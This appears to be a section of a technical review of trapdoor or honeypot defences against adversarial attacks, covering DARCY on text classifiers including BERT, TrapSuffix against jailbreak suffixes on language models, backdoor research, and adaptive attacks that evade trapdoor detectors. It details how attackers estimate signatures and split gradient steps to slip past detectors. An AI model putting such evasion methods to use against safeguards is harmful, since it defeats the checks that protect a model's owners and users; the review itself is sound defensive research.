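Le and colleagues then tested attackers who changed their search or knew more about the defence. One attacker did not know about the trapdoors but skipped the 20 most promising candidate words at each step. With one trapdoor word per label, the detection rate was often below 51%, and it was 1.6% for BERT on Sentiment Treebank. With five words per label, the rate was at least 71.5% in every test and usually above 85%, because the search could skip the strongest trapdoor word and still find others nearby.

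Another attacker knew that the model contained trapdoors but could not access the detector. This attacker ran the trigger search ten times, treated the results as possible trapdoors, trained a substitute detector, and designed attacks to avoid it. With one trapdoor word per label, the real detector caught almost none of these attacks. It caught about 90% in most cases with five words per label, and more than 98% with at least ten.

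More searches did not help the attacker, because they kept returning the same few trapdoor words. This is partly due to the attack that Le and colleagues chose. A search designed to find more varied triggers might reveal more of them.

When the attacker combined a substitute detector with skipping the top candidates, detection dropped by up to 20% with five or fewer trapdoor words per label. Le and colleagues found that 15 words restored detection, and that 30 were enough even when the attacker skipped the top 30 of 40 candidates. They report the substitute-detector tests only for the Movie Reviews and Subjectivity datasets.

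An attacker with access to the real detector could include it in the search. Detection then fell sharply no matter how many words the owner had planted, although the drop was smaller for the CNN with five words than with one. Le and colleagues concluded that access to the detector is key to a strong attack on this kind of defence.

### The 2024 evaluation

Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, confirmed this with IndisUAT, an attack that searches for phrases that mislead the classifier while keeping the detector's output close to its output for ordinary text. They call the attack black-box, but the search uses the detector's output, so the attacker has much the same advantage as the strongest attacker in the 2021 tests.

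With five trapdoor words, DARCY still detected 85% to 100% of ordinary universal triggers in their tests. The table gives its detection rates against IndisUAT, with false positive rates in brackets.

| Dataset | RNN | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 36.1% (19.6%) | 1.7% (3.2%) | 49.8% (30.5%) |
| Subjectivity | 48.5% (10.3%) | 9.2% (10.1%) | 57.6% (56.9%) |
| Sentiment Treebank | 53.5% (50.9%) | 8.2% (3.4%) | 100% (100%) |
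| AG News | 28.6% (11.6%) | 6.4% (8.3%) | 32.4% (13.1%) |

The CNN's detector flagged attacks less often than ordinary texts on three of the four datasets, and the attack reduced the CNN's accuracy to between 0.7% and 33.2%. The evidence for BERT is less clear. Peng and colleagues say the detection rate for BERT fell by at least 27.4 points on every dataset, but on Sentiment Treebank the detector flagged every text, ordinary or attacked.

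Another problem is that the false positive rates for the same model and dataset change with the attack, although the attack should not affect ordinary texts. On AG News, the RNN's rate was 41.3% in the test with ordinary triggers and 11.6% with IndisUAT. Peng and colleagues may have retrained the detector or used different ordinary texts. Many of the rates are also much higher than in 2021, so their version of DARCY may have been weaker than the original. These possibilities do not easily explain the CNN results, though, because the same detector design caught at least 99.5% of ordinary triggers.

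Planting more words makes the classifier less accurate. Peng and colleagues found that 50 trapdoors reduced the CNN's accuracy by 34.64%. Trapdoors also don't help detect attacks that replace words within a particular text. Against three such attacks, DARCY's detection rate was almost identical to its false positive rate. An owner can therefore use DARCY to catch copied or routinely generated triggers, as long as attackers can't access the detector, but needs other defences against other kinds of attack.

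### Recent work with language models

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 plant trapdoor words in text models to detect adversarial phrases. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) still studies the original threat to sentiment classifiers, but defends against it by retraining the model on the triggers.

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent successor to DARCY, protects language models that write answers. It addresses attacks that add an optimised string of words or symbols to a harmful question to make the model answer it. The method fine-tunes the model so that the attacker's search favours strings with planted tokens (words or parts of words), which usually lead to harmless answers. If an attack succeeds anyway, its string should contain a planted token that the owner can recognise.

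Du and colleagues tested five attacks on three models with 100 harmful questions, or 1,500 attempts. The average success rate was 53% without the defence. With it, they counted 124 successful attacks, which would be about 8%, and 109 of those contained a planted token. They treated those as defended, which leaves a success rate of about 1%. The abstract gives a figure below 0.01%, apparently because they added a percent sign to the fraction 0.01.

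One type of attack accounts for 91 of the 109 recognised cases. For the other four types, the owner could recognise only 18 of 33 successful attacks. The alarm matches only exact tokens, whereas DARCY can also recognise similar words. A single planted token triggers the alarm, and the calibration rule guarantees only that no more than 20% of ordinary prompts will trigger it. The paper uses "false positive rate" to mean the share of attacks that seem successful to the attacker but produce only harmless answers, not the share of ordinary prompts that trigger the alarm.

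Du and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew some or all of the planted tokens and avoided them. None of these attacks succeeded, which suggests that the training made the search itself harder. But the test used one attack on one model with 25 questions, and that attack had succeeded only 28% of the time without the defence.

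## Checking whether attacks follow the planted artefact

A trapdoor exposes an attack only if the attack makes use of it. The case for trapdoors combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **A shortcut exists.** Stamping the trapdoor on almost any image gives it the protected label.
- **Standard attacks take the shortcut.** An attack that ignores the defence produces activations like the trapdoor's.
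- **There is no other route.** Within the perturbation budget, every adversarial example that gets the protected label has such activations.

The owner can confirm that the shortcut exists by stamping test images. Shan and colleagues did this and found a success rate of at least 97%. The defence can catch attackers who ignore it only if standard attacks also use the shortcut. Stopping attackers who know about the defence would require that no other route exists.

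Some reviews treat these claims as one. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), an attacker with full access to the model "will have little choice but to produce the 'trapped' adversarial examples". *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still credits the method with an analytical proof that trapdoors shape attacks.

Attacks can succeed without following the trapdoor. Carlini in 2020 and Bryniarski and colleagues in 2021 found undetected adversarial examples within 8 brightness levels, and the defence's inventors confirmed the 2021 examples. The original tests against static attackers also suggest this, since the detector missed about 6% of SPSA attacks on traffic signs. But Carlini accepts that standard attacks on a trapdoored model share the trapdoor's characteristics.

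### What the two theorems prove

Theorem 1 of Shan and colleagues concerns a trapdoor Δ that gives the protected label *y*<sub>t</sub> with probability at least 1 − μ. If an attack adds the perturbation ε to image *x*, the theorem states that

$$\cos\big(g(x+\varepsilon),\,g(x+\Delta)\big)\ge\sigma \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr\big(F_\theta(x+\varepsilon)=y_t\big)\ge 1-\mu$$

where *g* gives the activations and σ is close to 1. Theorem 2 extends this to an attacker whose images come from a somewhat different distribution, and lowers the guarantee to 1 − (μ + ρ).

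Both theorems assume that the attack's activations resemble the trapdoor's and conclude that the attack succeeds. Detection requires the converse, that a successful attack must have activations like the trapdoor's.

Suppose a classifier has three neurons and outputs "bird" whenever the second activation plus the third exceeds the first. A trapdoor with activations (3, 0, 4) gets the label "bird", because 0 + 4 is more than 3. An attack with activations (0, 5, 0) gets the same label, but its cosine similarity to the trapdoor is 0, so the detector misses it even though the theorem is true for this classifier.

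Shan and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove attack inputs will have features very similar to the trapdoor's. They are more careful in their analysis, where they describe the trapdoor as a sufficient but not necessary condition for a successful attack and concede that attackers may not always follow it.

The proof of Theorem 1 has four steps:

1. Assume that the stamped image *x* + Δ gets the protected label with probability at least 1 − μ.
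2. Restate this as a condition on gradients. Shan and colleagues treat the last part of the network as linear, so they work with *g* alone and write

$$P\left[\frac{\partial\,[\ln g(x)-\ln g(x+\Delta)]}{\partial x}\ge\eta\right]\ge 1-\mu$$

   where η is the gradient value needed to reach the protected label.

3. Write the attack's activations as *g*(*x* + ε) = *g*(*x* + Δ) + γ, with γ much smaller than *g*(*x* + Δ). Treat γ as independent of *x*, so that its derivative is zero, and ignore it in the denominators.
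4. Replace *g*(*x* + Δ) with *g*(*x* + ε) in the inequality, which gives the attack the same probability bound.

The proof of Theorem 2 repeats these steps for the images used to plant the trapdoor. It then subtracts ρ to allow for the attacker using different images.

The most serious gap is in the second step. The attack starts at the original image, and the label of the stamped image does not determine the gradient there. Shan and colleagues write that the direction towards the stamped image becomes the main gradient for reaching the protected label, but they do not derive this. That statement is close to the claim that standard attacks take the shortcut, so it needs its own proof. The logarithm is also undefined for neurons with zero activation, which are common in these networks.

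The third step relies on further approximations. Cosine similarity ignores length, so (6, 0, 8) has a similarity of 1 to the trapdoor's vector (3, 0, 4), even though their difference γ is as long as the trapdoor's vector. Even when two vectors have equal length, a similarity of 0.9 allows γ to be 45% as long as either. The attacker also computes a different ε for each image, so γ generally depends on *x*. A small γ can still change quickly with *x*, just as the watermark decoder in the attractor method has a small output and a steep gradient.

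A simpler argument gives a similar conclusion without gradients. Suppose the protected label's logit leads every other logit by at least *m* on the stamped image. Let *v* be the largest distance between the last layer's weight vector for the protected label and its weight vector for any other label. Changing the activations by γ changes each lead by at most *v*‖γ‖, so the label stays the same if

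$$\|\gamma\|<\frac{m}{v}$$

With a lead of 6 and *v* = 2, the model gives the protected label to any input whose activations are within a distance of 3 of those of the stamped image. This confirms that the shortcut extends to inputs with activations similar to the trapdoor's, but it does not predict where an attack will go.

### Comparing attacks with the trapdoor

The evidence that standard attacks take the shortcut is experimental. Shan and colleagues ran six attacks on a traffic-sign model with one protected label and measured how closely the activations of the adversarial images matched the neuron signature. These images scored clearly higher than ordinary images, whereas on a model without a trapdoor the two had similar scores. The CIFAR-10 and face models gave similar results.

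The control model shows that planting the trapdoor caused the difference, but part of the difference may arise because attacked and stamped images share a label. On the trapdoored model, both get the protected label, and inputs with the same label tend to have similar activations just before the softmax. On the control model, the pattern has no special meaning, so stamped images presumably keep their original labels and have less in common with the attacks. The fairest comparison would be with ordinary images of the protected class.

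The layer-by-layer test makes the shared label less likely to be the full explanation. Signatures worked well from the third layer onwards, and the earlier of these layers are less closely tied to the final label.

The test with higher attack confidence is harder to interpret. Detection rates were 97% to 100%, which Shan and colleagues attribute to the trapdoor's shortcut attracting the attacks. But a higher confidence setting also pushes the activations closer to those typical of the protected label, which could raise the score independently of the trapdoor.

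Shan and colleagues also treat a detection rate of 94% as evidence that attacks follow the trapdoor at least 94% of the time. But at a 5% false positive rate, the detector flags any attack that scores higher than about 95% of ordinary images. If the threshold were a cosine similarity of 0.5, it would flag an attack that scored 0.55, which is not a close match, so the full distribution of scores is more informative than the detection rate.

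### Evidence from malicious backdoors

Untargeted attacks avoid the problem of the shared label, because the attacker does not choose which wrong label the image gets. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) ran such attacks on CIFAR-10 models with and without malicious backdoors. On a model without a backdoor, the attacked images were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 11% each. On backdoored models, more than 40% of the attacked images got the backdoor's target label, whichever of the ten labels that was.

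The effect appeared with several kinds of trigger, including patches, blended patterns, reflections and slight warping. Attacks on models with a planted trigger also produced features closer to those of triggered images than attacks on a clean model did. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the same similarity and suggests that attacks tend to activate the neurons that respond to the trigger.

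This supports the trapdoor's central idea, especially since nobody designed these backdoors as bait. But the figure is just above 40%, so more than half of the attacks could have reached other labels. A trapdoor for a single label would therefore be a poor defence against an attacker who accepts any wrong label.

Mu and colleagues also prove a result for linear classifiers, where the score for class *i* is *w<sub>i</sub>* · *x*. Adding a trigger *P* to any image changes the target's lead over class *i* by (*w<sub>t</sub>* − *w<sub>i</sub>*) · *P*, which must be large for the trigger to work. The vector *w<sub>t</sub>* − *w<sub>i</sub>* is also the gradient of that lead, so the gradient must point partly along the trigger. The trapdoor proof lacks this step, which works here because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient at the original image can differ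 greatly from the gradient near the image with the trigger added.

Even in the linear case, the guaranteed resemblance is moderate. If the classifier separates the ordinary training images by a very wide margin, the bound on the share of the perturbation's length that lies along the trigger approaches

$$\frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2+1}}\approx 0.38$$

That bound allows an angle of up to 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger. This is much closer than two random directions would usually be, but it does not support Mu and colleagues' description of the perturbation and trigger as very similar.

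Other backdoor research shows that a search can miss a shortcut. Neural Cleanse, a method for finding backdoors, looks for the smallest input change that produces each label and flags a label whose change is unusually small. *FaceHack* (2020) reports stark differences between the triggers planted in its models and the ones Neural Cleanse recovered. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that Neural Cleanse works against patches but can miss triggers spread across the image. Comparing recovered patterns with the real trigger by eye cannot show whether they produce similar activations. If they do, a trapdoor detector would flag the recovered patterns.

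### Testing whether the attack depends on the trapdoor

An attack could resemble the trapdoor without depending on it. A stronger test removes the model's response to the trapdoor and checks whether the attack still works. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, developed a suitable method for vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them together. For each layer *l*, they averaged the difference between the activations of *N* triggered images and those of their clean originals:

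$$r^l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,x_t)}\big(x_t^l-x^l\big)$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the triggered version of *x*. Subtracting the original removes most of the picture's own content, which a neuron signature retains as an average over many pictures. They then chose one layer's direction, *r̂*, and removed it from the network's weight matrices:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$$

This formula removes the direction completely if *r̂* has length 1. Across twelve CIFAR-10 models, the backdoor's average success rate fell from 97.6% to 0.3%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 95.4% to 93.9%. If the direction had represented the whole target class, removing it could have lowered accuracy by about ten points, since each class makes up a tenth of the test images. The direction therefore seems specific to the trigger. The method worked less well in one case, a blended trigger on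 CIFAR-100.

A tester could compute attacks on a trapdoored model, remove the trapdoor's direction, and run the same attacked images again. The model should no longer assign the protected label to images whose attacks depend on the trapdoor. Small changes to a network can also break an attack by chance, so the tester should repeat the test, removing a random direction instead. The difference in how many attacks fail would estimate how many depend on the trapdoor.

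### Attacks computed on another model

An attacker might avoid the trapdoor by computing adversarial examples on a model without it. If the examples transfer, meaning they also fool the protected model, the detector may find no trapdoor signature in them. Shan and colleagues tested this in 2020 with six targeted attacks from four kinds of source model.

| Where the attacker computes the attack | Result on the trapdoored model |
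|---|---|
| A copy with redundant neurons pruned | Less than 4.67% succeed |
| A substitute trained on the protected model's answers | More than 95% detected at a 5% false positive rate |
| A copy retrained to forget the trapdoor | 0% to 6.7% succeed |
| The original model without a trapdoor | 0% to 3.0% succeed |

Pruning reduced the copy's ordinary accuracy by more than 32%, so it was a poor stand-in for the protected model. An attacker could instead search for trapdoors with a backdoor scanner such as Neural Cleanse, but it found none in the models with every label protected. Its inventors had already acknowledged that it fails when more than 36% of labels have backdoors.

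To build the substitute, the attacker sent synthetic images to a traffic-sign model and trained a new network on the model's outputs. The substitute also learned the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues explain that the attacker must query the model near its class boundaries, and these queries can copy the trapdoor into the substitute. The high detection rate supports the claim that standard attacks follow the trapdoor, because the trapdoor influenced attacks even after it was copied to another network. The paper does not report how many of these attacks fooled the protected model, and the test covered only one protected label.

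In the unlearning test, the attacker knew the exact trapdoor and retrained a copy of the model until only about 2% of images stamped with it got the protected label, down from 99%. On traffic signs, the detector flagged 7.42% of the attacks computed on this copy, barely more than its 5% false positive rate. But at most 4.7% of the attacks succeeded on the protected traffic-sign model, so most of the undetected ones had failed, and the low detection rate doesn't show that the attacks beat the defence.

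Shan and colleagues were surprised that attacks built on the original clean model transferred so rarely to the trapdoored one. They call the result definitive and conclude that removing the trapdoor or rebuilding the original model will not help an attacker. They suggest that planting a trapdoor changes the model enough to prevent transfer.

Targeted attacks, however, often fail to transfer even between undefended models. In the CINIC-10 transfer tests by Zhang and colleagues, Carlini-Wagner succeeded against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier 3.0% of the time and Elastic Net 2.9%. In the trapdoor tests on CIFAR-10, both attacks succeeded 0% of the time when transferred from the clean model and 4.4% when transferred from the unlearned copy, which is slightly higher than the rates between undefended models.

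The comparison is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues trained the substitute on different data, which probably made transfer harder. But it shows why the trapdoor tests needed a baseline. Shan and colleagues could have measured transfer between two clean models trained on the same data. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 3% limit comes from the trapdoor and how much from the usual difficulty of targeted transfer.

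Transfer rates also depend on the type of attack. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a targeted version of FGSM that averages gradients over its steps transferred 14.3% of the time, while untargeted attacks transferred between 25% and 76% of the time. Shan and colleagues report only targeted transfer, so their results do not cover an attacker who would accept any wrong label.

The unlearning result is harder to explain as ordinary transfer failure, because the copy started with the protected model's weights, and attacks between such closely related models would probably transfer well. To check this, a tester could retrain a copy of a clean model on unrelated patterns for the same number of steps, then measure how often attacks on the copy also fool the original. If most did, the low transfer rates after unlearning would be good evidence that the trapdoor had changed which attacks work.

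Even then, poor transfer would show only that adversarial examples computed on other models rarely work on the trapdoored model. An attacker might still find others by attacking the trapdoored model directly.

### A trapdoor that attracts no attacks

Zhang and colleagues constructed a counter-example to the idea that a successfully planted trapdoor must attract attacks. Their model combines three networks. *C* classifies ordinary images, *W* identifies which class's trapdoor an image carries, and *D* estimates the probability that the image carries any trapdoor. The combined output is

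$$M(x)=D(x)\,W(x)+\big(1-D(x)\big)\,C(x)$$

Suppose *D* gives an ordinary truck image a probability of 0.001, while *C* scores "bird" at 0.05 and *W* scores it at 0.10. The combined score is 0.001 × 0.10 + 0.999 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05, almost all of it from the ordinary classifier, *C*. After the owner stamps the bird trapdoor on the image, *D*'s probability rises to 0.999 and *W* scores "bird" at 0.99, so the combined score is about 0.99. The model meets both training goals because it classifies ordinary images correctly and gives stamped ones the protected label.

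An attacker starts from the ordinary image and follows the gradient there. For the "bird" score, the gradient is

$$\nabla M=(1-D)\nabla C+D\,\nabla W+(W-C)\nabla D$$

The first term is nearly the full gradient of the ordinary classifier. The second is tiny because *D* is 0.001. The third depends on how quickly *D* changes. If *D* ends in a sigmoid, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, its gradient contains the factor *D*(1 − *D*), also about 0.001 here. Unless the earlier layers of *D* are very steep, the attack moves much as it would on the ordinary classifier and finds a natural weakness.

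Zhang and colleagues measured the gradients on 10,000 MNIST digits and found that the ordinary classifier contributed much more to them than the trapdoor did. They concluded that an attack on this model would not involve the trapdoor. However, they measured the gradient for the true label at unaltered images and do not report detection rates for complete attacks.

A targeted attack might behave differently. If *C* gave "bird" a score of only 0.00001, the trapdoor's contribution of 0.0001 would be ten times larger and could steer the attack. The designer could prevent this by making *D* exactly zero on any image without a clear trapdoor, which would leave only the ordinary classifier's gradient.

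With that change, the counter-example shows the gap in the proof of Theorem 1. The trapdoor is effective, as the theorem requires, but the gradient at an ordinary image does not lead towards it.

Normal training on stamped images may never produce a model with this structure, and the similarity tests suggest that it usually produces one that draws attacks towards the trapdoor. But the training goals do not guarantee this, so an owner who changes the pattern, network or training settings should test the new model with real attacks, even if the trapdoor success rate is high.

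### A checklist for testers

1. Train at least two control models without a trapdoor, using the same data and settings but different random starting weights. Train another control on stamped images with their correct labels, to separate the effect of the trapdoor from that of seeing the pattern.
2. Stamp the trapdoor on new images and count how many get the protected label. Repeat the test with every pixel change capped at the attacker's budget.
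3. At ordinary images, measure the cosine similarity between the attack's first step and the direction towards the stamped version. If the result is no higher than on the controls, the trapdoor may not be steering attacks at the start.
4. Run several standard attacks with small and large steps, many random starting points and different confidence settings. Keep only the examples that get the protected label, and compare their signature scores with those of ordinary images from the protected class. Run the same attacks on the controls. Report the number of attacks too, because even if all 100 match the signature, the true share that does not could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.
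5. Remove the trapdoor's direction from the model and count how many of the attacks stop working. Repeat with random directions.
6. Measure how often attacks transfer from a control to the trapdoored model and from one control to another. Test targeted and untargeted attacks separately.
7. Search for examples that get the protected label while keeping their activations away from the signature. One success within the budget proves that another route exists, but a failed search does not prove that there is none.

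## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Searching for attacks that avoid the trapdoor's signature requires a clear definition of success and an attack strong enough to meet it. By 2021, researchers had searched for such attacks on the trapdoor defence several times, with very different results.

### What counts as a success

An attack on a model with a detector succeeds only if a single image *x*′ meets three conditions:

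$$\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad F_\theta(x')=t,\qquad \cos\big(g(x'),S_t\big)\le\varphi_t$$

The first keeps every pixel change within the budget ε, the second gives the image the attacker's chosen label *t*, and the third keeps the image's similarity to that label's signature *S<sub>t</sub>* at or below the alarm threshold φ<sub>t</sub>.

A tester has to check all three on the same image. If 50 of 100 attacked images get the chosen label and 50 raise no alarm, the number that do both could be anything from 0 to 50.

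The third condition depends on the threshold, so Bryniarski and colleagues report success at two fixed false positive rates, 5% and 50%. At 50%, the system refuses half of all ordinary images, which hardly any service could accept. If attacks still have a high success rate at that setting, a stricter threshold cannot make the detector effective. They chose each attack's target at random from the wrong labels. An attacker who accepts any wrong label has an easier task, so a defence that fails this test would also fail against untargeted attacks.

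### How a weighted loss wastes the budget

Gradient descent reduces one number at a time, so attackers usually add the two goals together:

$$L(\theta,x',t)+\lambda\,\cos\big(g(x'),S_t\big)$$

The first term falls as the classifier's output moves towards the target label, and the second falls as the activations move away from the signature. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts.

This attack can fail even when a successful image exists. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an attacker has 8 units of change to divide between the two goals, and that a truck image needs 5 units to become a "bird" and 3 to avoid the alarm. If λ is too high, the attack might put 4 units toward each goal, which brings the alarm score well below the threshold, but the classifier still outputs "truck". If λ is too low, the attack might put 6 units toward "bird" and 2 toward avoiding the alarm, and the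 detector flags the image. Only a weight that produces a 5–3 split works, and the next image might need a 3–5 split.

Bryniarski and colleagues call this problem perturbation waste. An attack wastes part of its perturbation budget when it meets one condition by a wide margin but still fails another. The attacker does not know the right weight in advance, and the right weight may change during the search, because one that works for the last steps can send the first ones in the wrong direction. A tester who overlooks this will record many failed attacks and may wrongly credit the detector.

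The remedy is to work on one condition at a time. Until the classifier gives the image the target label, the attacker chooses each step only to get that label. Once it does, the attacker chooses each step only to lower the alarm score. The two kinds of step can still undo each other's progress, so a refined version removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. If brightening two pixels would help produce "bird" but brightening the second would also raise the alarm score, the refined attack brightens only the first.

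### The inventors' first adaptive tests

An earlier draft of *Using Honeypots to Catch Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* included three attacks designed to evade trapdoors. In one, the attacker took smaller steps to search the loss more carefully. Shan and colleagues found this attack largely ineffective, but trapdoors are best at catching attacks that take small steps.

Shan and colleagues also tested an attack that allowed larger changes to the image. They reasoned that an attacker might avoid the trapdoor by altering the Carlini-Wagner loss so that it no longer penalised changes below a chosen size. When they removed the size penalty completely on a traffic-sign model with one protected label, the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate fell by 9.69% and the average L2 change grew more than tenfold. The attack did not use the alarm score, so it was only partly adapted to the defence.

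The strongest of the three attacks assumed full knowledge of the trapdoor and added a loss term for similarity to its signature. The detector compared a random set of neurons, so the attacker had to guess which ones to use. The detection rate fell to 76.59%, and the L2 size of the change to the input grew 6.3-fold. Shan and colleagues concluded that even such an attacker had limited success. However, their loss combined three terms, for the size of the change, the label and detection, which made it even easier to balance badly than a loss with two.

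### Carlini's attacks in 2020

After a conference accepted the trapdoor paper, Carlini offered to test the defence, and Shan and colleagues gave him early access to their code. He began with the ordinary weighted loss. He tuned the weight λ by hand, settling on 8 after finding 5 too small and 10 too large. With 100 steps and changes of at most 8 brightness levels, the attack reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

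Shan and colleagues had tried a similar loss without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference. One possible reason is that their loss also penalised the size of the change, whereas he set a fixed limit on the size and used all of it for the other two goals. He also cites an AUC of 0.76 for their strongest test, but this seems to be the 76.59% detection rate, reported as an AUC by mistake.

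He then switched to working on one goal at a time, using the refinement that keeps the two kinds of step from undoing each other. The AUC fell to 0.02, and the detector caught none of the attacks at a 10% false positive rate. Attacked images now almost always scored lower than ordinary ones. The owner couldn't fix this by flagging low scores instead, because an attacker who knew about the new rule could stop lowering the score once it looked ordinary.

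The fall in AUC from 0.46 to 0.02 suggests that the attack using the weighted loss wasted much of its perturbation budget. But a detector with an AUC of 0.46 is already useless, so this waste does not fully explain why the inventors missed the problem in their own test. A simple attack with a well-chosen weight would have revealed it.

Carlini's note is somewhat unclear about the attacker's goal. His list of conditions requires a particular target label, but his formulas only push the image away from its true label, which is easier. The 2021 tests by Bryniarski and colleagues don't have this ambiguity, because they used only targeted attacks.

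### Estimating the signature from ordinary attacks

Carlini showed that an attacker who has the model but not the signature can estimate the signature by running a standard attack on many images and averaging the activations of the resulting adversarial images. The attacker then uses this average in place of the real signature. Carlini reports that this also breaks the defence, although he gives no separate AUC for it.

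The defence assumes that standard attacks produce activations like the trapdoor's. If they do, the average of those activations will be close to the trapdoor's signature. A trapdoor that attracts attacks more reliably therefore makes its signature easier to estimate accurately. Keeping the signature on a secure server adds little protection if the attacker can run attacks on the model and average their activations.

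### Two attacks with perpendicular activations

Carlini also gives a more general argument against relying on a signature. Suppose an attacker finds two adversarial versions of an image, with activation vectors at right angles to each other, and picks one at random. According to Carlini, the detector can't match both, so the detection rate can't exceed 50%.

The reason is geometric. For any signature *S*,

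$$\cos(a,S)^2+\cos(b,S)^2\le 1$$

The two cosines can't both be above 0.71, because their squares would then add up to more than 1. A detector with a threshold of at least 0.71 can therefore flag at most one version, so the attacker escapes at least half the time.

Carlini states the limit without this condition on the threshold, but the condition matters. A signature halfway between *a* and *b* has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, so a detector with a threshold of 0.6 would flag both. Whether an owner can use a threshold this low depends on how many ordinary images score above it.

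The attacker also has to find a suitable pair, and Carlini's note does not give one. This could be difficult in the digit and traffic-sign models, where activations in the signature layer are never negative. Two such activation vectors are orthogonal only if no neuron is active in both, yet both images may have to get the same label. The argument shows a weakness in comparing every attack with one direction, but it is not evidence that an attacker can fully exploit it in a given network.

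Several trapdoors per label would raise the limit on the detection rate. With a threshold of at least 0.71, each signature can match at most one of a set of mutually orthogonal attacks. If the detector checks *k* signatures and the attacker chooses at random among *n* such attacks, the detection rate is at most *k*/*n*. Two signatures could catch both versions in Carlini's example, so the attacker would need a third version to lower the limit to 67%.

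### Random neurons and extra trapdoors

Shan and colleagues accepted that Carlini's attacks broke the basic version and added them to the final paper in 2020, under the names Oracle Signature and Trapdoor Vault. Both attacks locate the detection signatures and then search for changes that avoid them. Shan and colleagues note that the attacks used far more computation than usual, up to 10,000 steps, but consider this reasonable for an attacker. Carlini's first attack, which had already brought the AUC below 0.5, needed only 100 steps.

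The main countermeasure was to compare a random, unpredictably changing subset of neurons, so the attacker could not tell which activations to adjust. On MNIST, using 5% of the neurons cut the attack's success rate from nearly 90% to about 40%. Planting several trapdoors per label helped only slightly.

An attack success rate of 40% is still high for a security measure. If the owner changes the subset for every input and each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, an attacker has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of succeeding at least once in three tries, and a 92% chance in five. Each failed attempt may raise an alarm, though, so random subsets would be more useful on a service that blocks a user after the first alarm than on one that only rejects the image.

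A better attack should also evade the defence more often. The similarity score varies between subsets, so an attack that barely passes on the full layer will fail on many of them, while one that passes by a wide margin should pass on most. The attacker can aim for a wider margin or average the alarm score over many random subsets during the search.

Shan and colleagues call these results preliminary and leave stronger attacks to future work. Carlini did not analyse the amended defence and called its security an open question. Shan and colleagues nevertheless say in the final paper's abstract that they validated trapdoors against strong adaptive attacks, and they do not mention there that the basic version had failed.

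### The 2021 test on CIFAR-10

In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues tested a version of the defence with neuron randomisation. They used the inventors' pretrained CIFAR-10 model with all labels protected, converted it from TensorFlow to PyTorch, and assumed the attacker had direct access to both the classifier and the detector. Because the conversion could have introduced errors, they sent their adversarial examples to the inventors, who confirmed that the examples evaded the original detector.

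The table gives the success rates of two attacks. The selective attack works on one goal at a time, and the orthogonal attack does the same while protecting progress on the other goal.

| Attack | Budget in brightness levels | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | about 2.5 | 99.8% | 50.5% |
| Orthogonal | about 2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Selective | 8 | 99.6% | 62.8% |
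| Orthogonal | 8 | 100% | 92% |

At a 5% false positive rate, working on one goal at a time was enough for the attack to succeed, and the refinement hardly mattered. The refinement made a large difference only at the 50% rate, where the attack has to score below a typical ordinary image. At the smaller budget, the detector did better than guessing only at false positive rates above 70%.

The paper's text and table give different figures for one of these results. The text reports a success rate above 99.9% "even at a 50% false positive rate", but the table gives 92% and 93% at that rate. The text's figure matches the table's values for a 5% false positive rate, so Bryniarski and colleagues may have paired it with the wrong threshold. With either figure, a model's owner would have no usable threshold.

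Their comparison with the original results also needs care. They say the inventors reported an attack success rate of 2%, and they list it under the budget of about 2.5 levels, although the inventors used 8. The 2% is close to the 2.5% of static attacks that the detector missed on CIFAR-10 in 2020. If that is its source, the rise from 2% to 100% reflects both the attacker's knowledge of the defence and a better attack method.

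At the smaller budget, the attacks reached their target labels undetected with pixel changes about a tenth as large as those a full-strength trapdoor can make.

### Trapdoors compared with passive detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested three passive detectors in the same way. Dense Layer Analysis passes a network's activations to a second classifier. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the outputs of two classifiers, one of which sees a transformed image. The third uses a technique from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in images, to detect disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the better of their attack results for each detector.

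| Detector | Success at 5% false positives, budget about 2.5 | Success at 5% false positives, budget 8 | Success at 50% false positives, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

Against this attacker, the trapdoor detector, which relies on a planted weakness, had no visible advantage over detectors that look for a natural difference. With the smaller budget, it did slightly worse than the other three. The steganalysis result is less comparable because that detector worked on larger photographs and the testers replaced its original classifier with a small neural network.

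Neither attack was always better. On Dense Layer Analysis, with the smaller budget and a 5% false positive rate, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack 37.4%. A tester who had run only the orthogonal attack would have underestimated the defence's vulnerability by more than half. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly, because an attack has to fit the design of the defence.

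### What the tests refuted

The 2020 and 2021 tests showed that attackers can avoid a trapdoor. They also showed that hiding the signature does not protect the basic version, because Carlini estimated the signature from the model. On CIFAR-10, leaving out a random sample of neurons did not help against an attacker with access to the detector.

They do not refute the finding that trapdoors catch many attacks from people who ignore the defence.

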